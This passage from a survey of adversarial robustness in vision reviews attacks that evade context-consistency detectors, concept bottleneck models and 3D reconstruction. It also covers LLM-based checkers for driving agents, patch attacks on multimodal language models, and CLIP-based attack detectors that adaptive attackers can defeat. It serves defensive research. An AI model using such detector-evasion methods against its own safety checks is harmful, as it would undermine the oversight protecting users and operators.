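| PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN | Feature squeezing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| PASCAL VOC, YOLO | SCENE-BERT | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| PASCAL VOC, YOLO | Feature squeezing | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| MS COCO, Faster R-CNN | SCENE-BERT | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| MS COCO, Faster R-CNN | Feature squeezing | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| MS COCO, YOLO | SCENE-BERT | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
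| MS COCO, YOLO | Feature squeezing | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

SCENE-BERT detects mislabeled and invented objects fairly well using only labels and rough positions. On MS COCO, it detects hidden objects barely better than chance, because a street scene with one pedestrian missing still looks normal. Yin and colleagues excluded images with a single object, which give the model no context.

SCENE-BERT also misses attacks that swap one object's label for another that fits the same scene, such as labeling a bus as a car. Yin and colleagues argue that these attacks do less harm, since a vehicle will avoid the bus under either label. This is reasonable for buses and cars, but hiding a pedestrian also leaves the scene consistent and could be fatal.

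A scene graph would describe the scene more fully because it also records relations between objects, such as a man riding a horse. Yin and colleagues decided against scene graphs because the software that extracts relations made too many mistakes on clean images. Later methods use scene graphs and common-sense reasoning to check image descriptions written by vision-language models, but *ORCA* (2025) notes that these methods "remain untested under adversarial settings".

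### Attacks that keep the scene consistent

Neither evaluation included an attacker who tried to get past the check. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, supplied one for SCEME. Their attack looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that produces the desired labels $C^*$ and also keeps the reconstruction errors low. In outline, it tries to solve

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L_{\text{cls}}(x+\delta, C^*) + \alpha \sum_i \ell\big(p_i, A_{c_i}(p_i)\big),$$

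where $p_i$ is the context profile of region $i$ in the altered image, $c_i$ is its predicted class, and $\alpha$ balances the two goals. PGD cannot minimise this sum directly. The choice of autoencoder changes whenever a predicted class changes, and SCEME's autoencoders are separate from the object detector, so no gradient passes between them. ADC therefore splits the problem into three steps:

1. Perturb the image until the object detector gives the desired labels, ignoring SCEME.
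2. Take the resulting context profiles and adjust them directly, without touching the image, so that the autoencoders reconstruct them better.
3. Perturb the image again so that the object detector gives both the desired labels and the adjusted profiles.

The perturbation budget was 10/255. Yin and colleagues report the fooling rate, which is the share of all attempted attacks that fool the object detector, and the bypass rate, which is the share of those successful attacks that SCEME fails to flag. The last column shows the product of the two, which is the share of all attempts that both fool the detector and bypass SCEME. Each cell gives the figure for an ordinary attack, which ignores SCEME, followed by the figure for ADC.

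| Dataset and attack | Fooling rate | Bypass rate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, miscategorisation | 97.0% / 88.6% | 19.9% / 90.5% | 19.3% / 80.2% |
| PASCAL VOC, hiding | 98.6% / 98.6% | 30.1% / 87.2% | 29.7% / 86.0% |
| PASCAL VOC, appearing | 90.5% / 68.2% | 43.6% / 96.4% | 39.5% / 65.7% |
| MS COCO, miscategorisation | 93.1% / 86.9% | 11.9% / 83.7% | 11.1% / 72.7% |
| MS COCO, hiding | 97.3% / 90.8% | 11.2% / 75.5% | 10.9% / 68.6% |
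| MS COCO, appearing | 78.1% / 66.4% | 19.4% / 86.1% | 15.1% / 57.1% |

In most cases, as the paper says, ADC fools the object detector over 85% of the time and bypasses SCEME over 80% of the time, but it does both together less often. SCEME still makes the attacker's task harder, since ADC fools the detector less often than the ordinary attack does in five of the six rows.

However, SCEME barely works as a detector against ADC on PASCAL VOC. Yin and colleagues set its threshold so that 90% of clean images pass, and between 87% and 96% of ADC's successful attacks passed too. A threshold with fewer false alarms would let even more attacks through. ADC needed only ten updates for its first step and one each for its second and third.

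The attacker does not need SCEME's weights. When Yin and colleagues computed the attack on their own copy of the system, trained on different images, 92.3% of successful miscategorisation attacks bypassed the original. The attacker also does not need to alter the whole image. When only the target object was changed, the fooling rate for miscategorisation fell to 66.7%, but the bypass rate was still 88.7%. If SCEME relied mainly on the rest of the scene, leaving the rest unchanged should have made evasion much harder.

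Attacks on the whole image sometimes changed the scene to fit the false label. In one, a car became a television and part of the car park became a table. In another, a car became a bicycle and a person appeared on top of it. On MS COCO, attacks succeeded less often in images with more objects, perhaps because the attacker had more labels to keep consistent.

ADC attacked only SCEME. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) attacked a simpler check that uses only labels. It accepts an image if every pair of detected classes has appeared together in some training image. For example, to make the detector label a crosswalk as a boat, the attacker therefore also makes it label the stop sign as water. The attack first lists the classes that occur with the desired label, then uses a table of past success rates to choose the easiest new label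 for every other object. The attacker runs PGD once, without querying the target system.

At a budget of 10/255, this attack fooled Faster R-CNN and passed the check in 70.6% of attempts when the attacker had the network's weights, compared with 30.4% for an attack that chose labels at random. When Cai and colleagues transferred the images to three other object detectors, the rates were 23–28% with consistent labels and 14–18% with random ones. They did not test SCENE-BERT, but it also uses only labels and rough positions, so an attacker who can choose a plausible set of labels should be able to pass it.

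Unlike a list of labels, SCENE-BERT takes the position of objects into account. *GLOW* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to the layout of the scene. The method searches the training images for one that already contains the desired object in a similar place, matches its other objects to those in the attacked image, and copies their labels, so the target scene is close to a real photograph. Context can help an attacker even when there is no check to evade, because object detectors already use surrounding objects to some extent. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) found that changes consistent with the scene transferred better between detectors, by up to 20 percentage points.

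### Rare scenes that are real

Under the rule used by Cai and colleagues, a pair of classes that never appeared together in training counts as evidence of an attack, however clearly both objects are visible. Their paper's standard example of an inconsistent scene is a boat next to a stop sign, which can also occur when someone tows a boat through a town. The 80 classes of MS COCO form 3,160 pairs, and a dataset can easily miss some that occur in real life.

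Cai and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, which requires a pair of objects to have appeared together in the training images more than a set number of times. Raising that number leaves an attacker fewer consistent scenes, but it also flags more real scenes that are unusual. Collecting more training images reduces these false alarms but gives the attacker more permitted combinations.

A learned check such as SCEME has no list of forbidden pairs, but it too needs enough examples to learn what is normal. MS COCO has so few examples of some classes that Li and colleagues trained autoencoders for only the 11 classes with the most context profiles. They measured false alarm rates on the datasets' own test images, which resemble the training images. A car on an unfamiliar road could encounter unusual scenes more often. Even the 10% false alarm rate in the ADC experiments would mean an average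 of one false alarm per second for a camera that checks ten independent images a second.

An attack on one object can also make a detector flag a different one. In one of SCEME's test images, the attacker changed the label of a horse, and SCEME flagged the unaltered person beside it. SCEME had correctly detected an attack on the image, but a system that discarded only the flagged object would have removed the person and kept the mislabeled horse. Li and colleagues say SCEME rarely flagged the wrong object.

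### Language models and CLIP as the checker

A general-purpose language model is trained on text about far more situations than MS COCO shows, so it might recognise that a boat can travel by road. In *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2024) gave such models a written description of the traffic around a simulated car, including each object's recent history. Their system, HUDSON, prompts the model to look for inconsistencies and then choose a safe action. GPT-4 detected 83% of the attacks and chose a safe action in 86%. Llama-3-8B, an open-source model, detected 64% and chose a safe action in 74%. Safe choices outnumber detections because a model can choose a safe action without recognising the attack.

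About half of GPT-4's explanations were about changes over time, such as a stop sign that became a 100 km/h sign as the car approached, and only a quarter were about context. The result therefore mostly supports comparing successive frames, and it depends on the assumption that the first frames are free of attacks.

Song and colleagues gave the language model text instead of images because an attacker who can alter what the camera sees could otherwise fool both the object detector and the checker at once. *PhysPatch* (2025) demonstrates such attacks on multimodal language models used for driving, using a physical patch with optimised shape, position and content. A text-only checker avoids this problem, but the attacker can still change the objects and positions in the description.

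Recent detectors based on CLIP mostly look for signs of tampering and do not check whether the objects belong together. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares an image with ten phrases, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels", and combines the similarities into one score, using 200 clean images to set the weights. The wording matters a great deal, since a phrase that meant nearly the same as an effective one separated clean and attacked images poorly. The tests used attacks on four image classifiers, not on CLIP. Every step from the pixels to the score is differentiable, so an adaptive attacker could add the score to the loss, as ADC does with reconstruction error.

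A CLIP-based check can fail even without that extra term if the attacker used CLIP to compute the perturbation. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested a check that compares CLIP's embedding of an image with its embeddings of copies slightly altered, for example, by blurring or compression. A large difference is supposed to indicate an attack. For attacks computed on CLIP, the check's scores for clean and attacked images overlapped so much that it could hardly tell them apart.

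Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, also compare an image with altered copies, but add other measurements. Their detector records how strongly CLIP matches the image to many general phrases, whether related phrases get similar scores, and how far the pattern departs from that of clean images. A small network then uses these measurements to classify the image as clean or attacked. Their main tests use attacks computed on the same CLIP model that the detector uses, which is a harder setting than that of Krakover and colleagues. They also test attacks designed with knowledge of the detector. They present the response patterns as a complementary signal for detection.

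*VALD* (Kadvil and Tal, 2026) protects large vision-language models by detecting attacks and then trying to correct the model's response. It starts with a low-compute check of whether the image stays consistent under changes that preserve its content. Harder cases go to a second check, which looks for discrepancies between text embeddings. The system uses a powerful language model only when necessary, to combine several responses and try to recover the correct one. This addresses the main limitation of detection alone, but recovery begins only if the earlier checks detect the attack.

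## Classifiers that reason through named concepts and rules

An object's own properties can count against a label, as its surroundings do in a context check. A concept bottleneck model uses only the object's own properties. It first scores the image for a list of named concepts, such as "has wheels" or "has a curved beak", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. The prediction for an image $x$ is $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the network that scores the concepts and $f$ is the classifier. Often $f$ is a single linear layer, so a user can see how much each concept contributed to the decision.

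Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. It needs training images that people have labelled with concepts as well as classes. Many tests use CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with properties such as wing colour and beak shape. The argument for robustness resembles the one for part-based models, in that an attacker who wants the classifier to mistake a hawk for a crane would have to change the beak, legs and plumage together. Whether that is true depends on how many concepts separate the two classes and how hard each one is to change.

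### How many wrong concepts a class can survive

Suppose a model answers yes (1) or no (0) for each concept in an image. Each class has a code, which lists the answers expected for that class, and the model chooses the class whose code differs from the model's answers in the fewest places.

| Class | Wheels | Engine | Wings | Pedals | Exhaust pipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
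| Motorcycle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With only wheels, engine and wings, the codes for bicycle and motorcycle are 100 and 110. They differ in one place, so an attacker who flips "engine" changes the label from bicycle to motorcycle. With all five concepts, the codes differ in three places. Flipping "engine" now gives 11010, which is one step from the bicycle's code and two from the motorcycle's, so the label stays correct. If the attacker also flips "exhaust pipe", the result is 11011 and the label changes.

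In general, let every pair of codes differ in at least $d$ places. After $t$ flips, the answers are $t$ places from the correct code and at least $d-t$ from any other. The correct code is still the nearest if $t < d/2$, so the model tolerates up to

$$\Big\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \Big\rfloor$$

wrong concepts.

This guarantee assumes that every concept counts equally. A concept bottleneck model normally learns its weights, so one concept can outweigh the rest. If "engine" adds 5 points to either the bicycle or the motorcycle score, and "pedals" and "exhaust pipe" add 1 each, the bicycle score leads by 7 on a clean bicycle image. Flipping "engine" alone puts the motorcycle score ahead by 3.

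The guarantee also depends on how many concepts flip, whereas the attacker is limited by how much the pixels change. All the concept scores come from the same image and often from the same network. Engines and exhaust pipes usually appear together in photographs, so a network may detect both from the same pixels, and one perturbation may flip both. Adding the second concept then lengthens the code without making the attack harder.

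Nothing in the design blocks gradients. A linear layer is differentiable, and if a model rounds its concept scores to 0 or 1, the attacker can run PGD using the unrounded scores.

### Changing the explanation but not the class

An attacker may try to falsify a model's explanation without changing the predicted class. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) built three such attacks in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*. Concept erasure removes a concept the model had found in the image, concept introduction adds concepts it had not found, and concept confounding does both. Each attack follows the gradient of a weighted sum, with one term for the targeted concepts and one for the predicted class, and stops if the class changes.

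In one example, a model grades arthritis in a knee X-ray using ten medical concepts. The attack adds severe bone spurs to the model's explanation without changing the grade. A doctor who trusted the explanation might prescribe medicine or even surgery for a problem that does not exist.

Sinha and colleagues drew 500 test images each from CUB, the X-rays, and a version of MNIST with 12 concepts. The table shows what share of attempts to erase a single concept succeeded. The last row is for their defence, robust concept learning (RCL).

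| Model | MNIST | CUB | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and class trained together | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Concepts trained first, then the class | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| RCL | 18% | 23% | 1% |

An attack that ignored the concept scores erased at most 4% of concepts, so the attacker has to target those scores. The high success rates fit the code calculation, because the CUB model uses so many concepts (112) that one wrong concept can easily leave the predicted species unchanged.

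The confounding attack on the X-rays moved the concept values by 0.57 on average in the model that learned concepts and classes together, and by 1.06 in the model that learned concepts first. This contradicts Sinha and colleagues' view that joint training is riskier because the concepts pick up spurious links to the classes.

The perturbation limits are hard to interpret. The attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, but the stated limits are 0.2 for CUB, 30 for MNIST and 10 for the X-rays. If 0.2 is on the same scale as the pixels, it equals 51/255, nearly 13 times the usual ImageNet limit. But the erasure attack takes at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001, so it could never reach 0.2 on that scale. Yet raising the limit to 0.4 increased its success on CUB from 65% to 99%. The experiments show that explanations can change while the class stays the same, but they don't show how small a perturbation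 is enough.

RCL is adversarial training on clean and attacked images, with attacks that target the concepts instead of the class. On CUB, this raised the classification error from 19% to 28% and the concept error from 13% to 18%. Sinha and colleagues tested only whether the explanation withstands attack, so we don't know whether RCL makes the class harder to change.

### The smallest change in concept space

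Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, looks at attacks on the class and calculates how far the concept scores have to move to change it. A linear classifier allows an exact answer. If class $y$ leads class $t$ by a margin $m$, and $w_y$ and $w_t$ are the two classes' weights, the shortest change that closes the gap has length

$$\frac{m}{\|w_t - w_y\|_2}.$$

This change moves each concept in proportion to the difference between its two weights, so it tends to shift many concepts slightly instead of flipping one.

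Sridhar trained models on 15 CUB species with 312 concepts. In the ordinary model, the average change needed was 0.46, less than half the change made by flipping one concept from 0 to 1. The proposed defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss, weighted by $\lambda_s$, that rewards larger minimum changes.

| $\lambda_s$ | Accuracy | Reported change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary model) | 72.2% | 0.46 |
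| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

The abstract reports a required change of over 4,200 alongside an accuracy loss of at most 2.2%, but the model with a required change of 4,249.58 lost 10.6 points of accuracy.

That figure cannot be a true minimum. Each concept score lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 scores are never more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the model gives different labels to different images, then every image is within 17.7 of a set of scores that produces another class. The very large figures may come from a second formula in the paper, for finding a point where all 15 classes nearly tie, which can be much further away than the nearest class boundary.

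Sridhar also argues that robustness to changes in the concept scores gives robustness to changes in the pixels. If the concept scores change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the image, a concept change of length $s$ needs a pixel change of at least $s/L$. But $L$ can be very large for a neural network, and SPECTRA does not limit $L$ in the network that scores the concepts. The only evidence from altered pixels is two example images, one attacked with PGD and one with noise. SPECTRA kept its label on both, but the paper reports no robust accuracy for pixel attacks.

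### Attacks through an image generator

Earlier studies disagreed about whether a concept bottleneck improves robustness. Bader Rasheed and colleagues reported in 2024 that it improves accuracy under weak and moderate attacks, while Sinha and colleagues found the concepts themselves fragile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, attribute the disagreement to differences in what each study perturbed and measured.

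Zhang and colleagues controlled the perturbation with an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers (the latent vector) into a picture. An extra layer inside the generator represents named concepts. The attacker can alter either the latent vector or the concepts before the generator produces the picture. Zhang and colleagues call a change to the latent vector a geometric perturbation, although it need not rotate or shift anything.

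Researchers compared a ResNet-50 with a concept bottleneck model built on the same network, using generated images of birds and 15 concepts. They kept only images to which both models gave the same label and treated that label as correct, so both started at 100% accuracy. The attack was APGD with the cross-entropy loss, run through the whole pipeline from the generator to the class scores.

| What the attack changes | Budget | ResNet-50 | Concept bottleneck |
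|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent vector | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck helps against geometric attacks but gives attackers a new target in concept space. The advantage against latent attacks might not hold under a stronger test, because cross-entropy is only one of AutoAttack's losses, and a network that withstands an attack using it can still fail when the attack uses another. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as a stress test, not a direct comparison of the two models.

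Their other results do not favour the bottleneck. Random latent noise of size 0.05 changed 31.4% of its predictions and 27.1% of ResNet-50's, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. They also used randomised smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The method guarantees, with high confidence, that no latent perturbation below a certain length can change that answer. At a noise level of 0.10, the guaranteed length averaged 0.103 for ResNet-50 and 0.092 for the bottleneck.

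The claim about a new target has a different problem, because the attack changes the generator's concepts rather than the classifier's own concept layer. The generator then produces an image of a different bird, which both classifiers receive. That is why the attack also works on ResNet-50, which has no concept layer. If the new bird has different wings or a different beak, another species label may be correct.

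Robustness seems to depend more on how well the concepts separate the classes than on the bottleneck. Flipping one of the 15 bird concepts changed 42.7% of ResNet-50's predictions and 45.0% of the bottleneck's. On RIVAL-10, which has ten everyday classes and 18 concepts, flipping five concepts changed less than 1% of either model's predictions. This fits the code calculation, since ten distinct classes can lie much further apart than 200 bird species.

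When Zhang and colleagues added ten similar classes to RIVAL-10, the effect of the bottleneck depended on the underlying network. Under latent noise of size 0.3, the bottleneck lowered the share of changed predictions from 8.01% to 6.10% with ResNet-50 but raised it from 6.68% to 9.95% with DenseNet-161, another convolutional network. They did not test direct attacks on pixels and say their results do not replace such tests.

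### Rules that spread an error

A classifier can also use explicit rules to combine what it recognises. Neuro-symbolic systems of this kind use neural networks for recognition and logic or probability for reasoning. In *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, Teso (2020) uses a small worked example, not an experiment, to show that a correct rule can make an attack worse.

A system is given two images of digits from 1 to 4 and a rule that the digits add up to 5, so the allowed answers are (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). A network assigns a probability to each digit in each image, and the system picks the allowed pair whose probabilities have the highest product. The images show a 1 and a 4. For the first image, the network gives 90% to "1" and 10% to "2". The second image is so unclear that every digit gets about 25%, with "4" very slightly ahead. The system answers (1, 4),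 and the rule raises its confidence in that pair from about 23% to 90%.

Now an attacker perturbs only the first image, so that "1" gets 10% and "2" gets 90%. Without the rule, the answer would be (2, 4), with one digit wrong. The rule forbids this pair, so the system answers (2, 3) with 90% confidence, and both digits are wrong.

The damage depends on how unclear the second image is. If the network gave "4" a probability of 97% and the other digits 1% each, the pair (1, 4) would score 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097 and (2, 3) would score 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so applying the rule would correct the error. Any two of the four allowed pairs differ in both digits, so getting a single digit wrong always produces a disallowed pair. But the rule cannot identify which digit is wrong, so the system has to rely on the network's confidence, which the attacker controls.

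The rule does not stop PGD either, because the probability of each pair is a product of network outputs divided by a sum, and gradients pass through that calculation. Teso concludes that making each network robust separately is not enough, and adds that knowing the rule might help an attacker produce a chosen wrong answer.

### Rules that correct an error

Codes that are further apart make correction possible. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, build this into the reasoning stage. A neural probabilistic circuit (NPC) has two components. Neural networks estimate attributes such as colour and shape, which may have more than two values. A probabilistic circuit, trained separately, models how classes and attributes occur together. The prediction adds up every combination of attributes $a = (a_1, \dots, a_K)$:

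$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} P(y \mid a) \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(a_k \mid x).$$

RNPC, the robust version, keeps both components and changes only how it combines them. It finds the smallest number of attributes, $d$, in which the typical combinations of any two classes differ, and sets a radius $r = \lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$. As evidence for a class, it then counts the total probability of all combinations that differ from one of that class's typical combinations in at most $r$ attributes.

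For example, a no-entry sign could be described by three attributes, "red", "circle" and "slash", each with two possible values. If the only other class differs in all three, $r = 1$. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of "red" to 0.1 and leaves "circle" and "slash" at 0.9. The correct combination then has a probability of 0.081. Most of the rest, 0.729, goes to a blue circle with a slash, which may be absent from the circuit's training data and may be linked to the wrong class. RNPC adds up the combinations with at most one wrong attribute, which gives the no-entry sign 0.828. If the attack also lowers "circle" to 0.1, this total drops to 0.172, and RNPC predicts the other class.

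Chen and Zhao created four datasets and restricted the allowed combinations so that $d$ was between 3 and 5. In two of them, each image joins three or five handwritten digits and the class is their sum. They used PGD to attack one attribute at a time. On the five-digit images, at an L∞ budget of 0.11 (about 28/255), NPC's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. On a set of synthetic faces, the two did equally well. RNPC's lead was greatest when the number of attacked attributes did not exceed the radius. It reached 45 percentage points over the best alternative when one of three digits was attacked, and 37 points when two of five were.

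Joined digits suit this method because each attribute has its own part of the image. On traffic signs, colour and shape share the same pixels, and an attack on one attribute also reduced accuracy on the others, which Chen and Zhao call attack propagation. In their traffic sign data, for instance, every diamond-shaped sign is white, so a network may use the shape to decide the colour. The radius for this dataset is 1, so the method can tolerate only one wrong attribute. RNPC did no better here than NPC, and both models' lead over ordinary concept bottleneck models shrank as the attack budget grew.

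The tests also omit an obvious attack, which is to aim PGD at the class itself. RNPC's class scores are sums and products of the networks' outputs, so an attacker could differentiate through them. Chen and Zhao's threat model covers only attacks that make the attributes wrong, and the change that most damages the attributes may not be the one that most harms the class. They prove, assuming that the attributes are independent given the image, that NPC's class probabilities cannot shift more than its attribute probabilities. The circuit therefore adds no weakness of its own, but the proof does not limit how far an attack can shift the attributes.

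To reduce attack propagation, Chen and Zhao trained the attribute networks on images attacked through one randomly chosen attribute at a time. Attacks on one attribute then did less harm to the others, and both NPC and RNPC beat the other models on traffic signs at every budget. However, Chen and Zhao describe this adversarial training only for NPC and RNPC, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the reasoning stage.

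## Models that predict or use 3D geometry

Some vision models predict or use the 3D structure of a scene. Some learn to estimate depth (how far each point is from the camera) alongside a recognition task, and others reconstruct a whole scene from a few photographs. Learning geometry might make recognition harder to fool, and the predicted geometry might itself be hard to corrupt. These are separate questions, because a network could label a car correctly under attack and still place it 50 metres too far away.

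### Learning depth alongside recognition

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, trained single networks to do several tasks at once. All the tasks share a backbone that extracts features, and each has its own decoder. An attacker who wants to spoil all $M$ tasks follows the gradient of their average loss, which is the average of the separate gradients $r_1, \dots, r_M$. If these are independent, with mean zero and the same expected squared length $\sigma^2$, they partly cancel:

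$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M} r_c\Big\|_2^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

A small perturbation can raise the loss by roughly its own length times the length of the gradient, so the damage shrinks by a factor of $1/\sqrt{M}$. With four tasks, the attacker needs twice the L2 budget to raise the average loss by the same amount. Real vision tasks are correlated, which weakens the effect. If every pair of gradients has correlation $\rho$, the factor becomes

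$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\rho}{M}}.$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, four tasks give 0.79 instead of 0.5, and no number of tasks brings it below 0.71.

The argument applies only to attacks on all the tasks at once. An attacker targeting one task follows that task's own gradient, and the formula does not imply that this gradient is smaller. Experiments are needed to show whether predicting depth protects recognition in that case.

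Mao and colleagues tested this with semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class, divided by their combined area and averaged over classes. A perfect score is 100. On Taskonomy, a set of indoor photographs, a network trained only on segmentation scored 13.4 under 50-step PGD at a budget of 4/255. The table shows how much adding a second training task changed that score when the attack targeted only segmentation.

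| Second task | Change in segmentation score under attack |
|---|---|
| Depth along the camera's axis | +44.6% |
| Surface orientation | +24.5% |
| 2D keypoints | +17.5% |
| Depth as straight-line distance | +11.6% |
| Surface curvature | +11.5% |
| Reconstructing the input image | +5.6% |
| 3D keypoints | +3.1% |

Learning depth gave the best result, a rise to about 19.3. But one of the two kinds of depth helped almost four times as much as the other, although they contain nearly the same information. 2D keypoints also helped more than 3D ones. Chance differences between training runs, or the weight given to the second task, may explain part of this pattern. Performance under attack improved in 90 of the 110 pairs of tasks, by an average of 10.2%.

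On Cityscapes street scenes, training on extra tasks raised the segmentation overlap score from 5.0 to 6.2 under Houdini, an attack that targets this score directly. Adversarial training without extra tasks raised it to 17.1. Adding depth prediction to adversarial training raised it to 19.5, while adding image reconstruction raised it only to 17.4. This is the best evidence that depth itself helps. However, the adversarially trained baseline was trained on attacks against segmentation only, while the multitask networks were trained on attacks against all their tasks.

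All four attacks in the main experiments use gradients, so their results can't rule out gradient masking. Mao and colleagues also didn't test whole-image classification, which may benefit less. They suggest that segmentation is already hard to attack because each pixel acts as a separate task.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, re-examined the claim and concluded that blindly adding tasks, or weighting them, "provides a false sense of robustness". They still think well-chosen tasks can make a model more robust. The Taskonomy results fit this view, since the effect of a second task ranged from a 17% loss to a 59% gain. Together, the two papers support testing particular combinations of tasks and undermine the broader claim that networks are fragile because they learn too few tasks.

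Later work has added auxiliary tasks to adversarial training. *GAT* (2023) reports 56.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, higher than eight other adversarial training methods. CIFAR-10 has no depth or surface labels, so this result is evidence for auxiliary tasks in general but provides little evidence about geometric ones.

### Changing the object's shape

A perturbation can also start in three dimensions. In *MeshAdv*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) attacked image classifiers by altering a mesh, a surface made of small connected triangles. A renderer $R$ turns the mesh $S$ into an image, given the camera position $P$ and the lighting $L$, and the classifier $g$ labels the result. Their renderer is differentiable, so gradients pass from the label back through the image to the corners (vertices) of the triangles. The attacker then searches for an altered mesh that minimises

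$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(g(R(S^{\text{adv}}; P, L)),\, y'\big) + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \|\Delta v_i - \Delta v_q\|_2^2 .$$

The first term pushes the prediction towards the wrong label $y'$. The second penalises differences between the displacement $\Delta v_i$ of each vertex and those of its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(i)$, which keeps the deformation smooth. The same method can recolour the mesh's triangles instead of changing its shape.

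Xiao and colleagues used objects from seven classes, such as aeroplanes, bicycles and chairs, and gave each a uniform colour to remove texture cues. For each class, they selected 72 combinations of camera and lighting under which both classifiers, DenseNet and Inception-v3, labelled the object correctly. They then tried to make the classifiers mislabel every object as each of the other six classes. Shape changes and colour changes both succeeded in 98.6% to 100% of attempts. People who saw the altered images for two seconds chose the true class over the attacker's target class 99.3% of the time.

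The largest shape changes were at sharp edges and other strongly curved areas near the camera. Moving a vertex there tilts the surrounding surface and changes how it reflects light, so a small dent can change many pixels without changing the object's overall shape.

All views of the object show the same altered surface, so comparing them would not expose an inconsistency. A depth sensor would also measure that surface correctly. Varying the viewpoint still makes the attack harder. When Xiao and colleagues optimised a shape for 15 camera angles spread between 15° and 75°, it produced the chosen label in 48% of new views from that range. Over a narrower range, 45° to 60°, the figure was 79%.

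The attack's success also depends on the renderer. With the same camera and lighting, images from the photorealistic renderer Mitsuba fooled the classifiers about 60% of the time, but seldom made them predict the attacker's chosen class. The objects were all computer models, so the results do not show how well manufactured copies would work.

The classifiers in this study had no 3D knowledge, so the results don't show whether a classifier such as NOVUM, which matches images to 3D models of objects, would do better. It might, because a dented aeroplane is still much closer in shape to an aeroplane than to a bicycle. But the matching relies on features that a neural network extracts from pixels, and an attacker could perturb those features directly. Tests with occluded or corrupted images would not answer the question, because that damage isn't chosen to fool the model.

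### Collapsing a reconstruction from several views

VGGT (Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer) takes one or more photographs of a scene and predicts, in a single pass, the camera positions, a depth map for each photograph and a point cloud (a set of 3D points on the visible surfaces). Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, trained a second network to attack it.

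VGGT combines evidence from all the photographs. If a perturbation distorts a wall in one view but the other views still show its true position, the network can partly recover. An attacker therefore has to coordinate the changes across views. Adding the same pattern to every photograph doesn't do this, because a given surface appears at a different place and angle in each.

The attacking network, MVAP-G, works as follows:

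1. It cuts each view into patches of 16×16 pixels, turns every patch into a vector, and adds a learned marker for the view.
2. In each layer, every patch gathers information from its own view and from all the others. With $z_t$ for the patch vectors of view $t$ and $D$ for their dimension, the information gathered is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{z_t z_k^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}}\Big) z_k .$$

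3. An output stage converts the vectors into a perturbation for every pixel and clips it to the budget.

Similar patches in different views influence one another most, so the changes to one view can depend on the other views. MVAP-G is trained to minimise the average distance of VGGT's predicted points from the origin, $\frac{1}{|\hat P|}\sum_{p \in \hat P}\|p\|_2$, which pulls the whole scene towards a single point. A further term penalises visible changes. Training requires VGGT's gradients, but the trained generator attacks a new scene in one pass without them.

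Song and colleagues measured the damage by Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point in one point cloud to the nearest point in the other, in both directions. The table compares the clouds from clean and altered photographs. COCO contains single photographs, while LLFF and CO3D show scenes and objects from several angles.

| Perturbation | COCO, 1 view | LLFF, 8 views | LLFF, 25 views | CO3D, 8 views | CO3D, 25 views |
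|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.534 | 0.941 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.672 |
| One fixed pattern for all images | 0.565 | 0.980 | 1.043 | 0.671 | 0.659 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 1.361 | 1.803 | 1.834 | 1.890 | 1.913 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 1.535 | 1.817 | 1.925 | 1.958 | 2.00 |
| MVAP-G | 1.566 | 1.857 | 1.910 | 2.011 | 2.047 |

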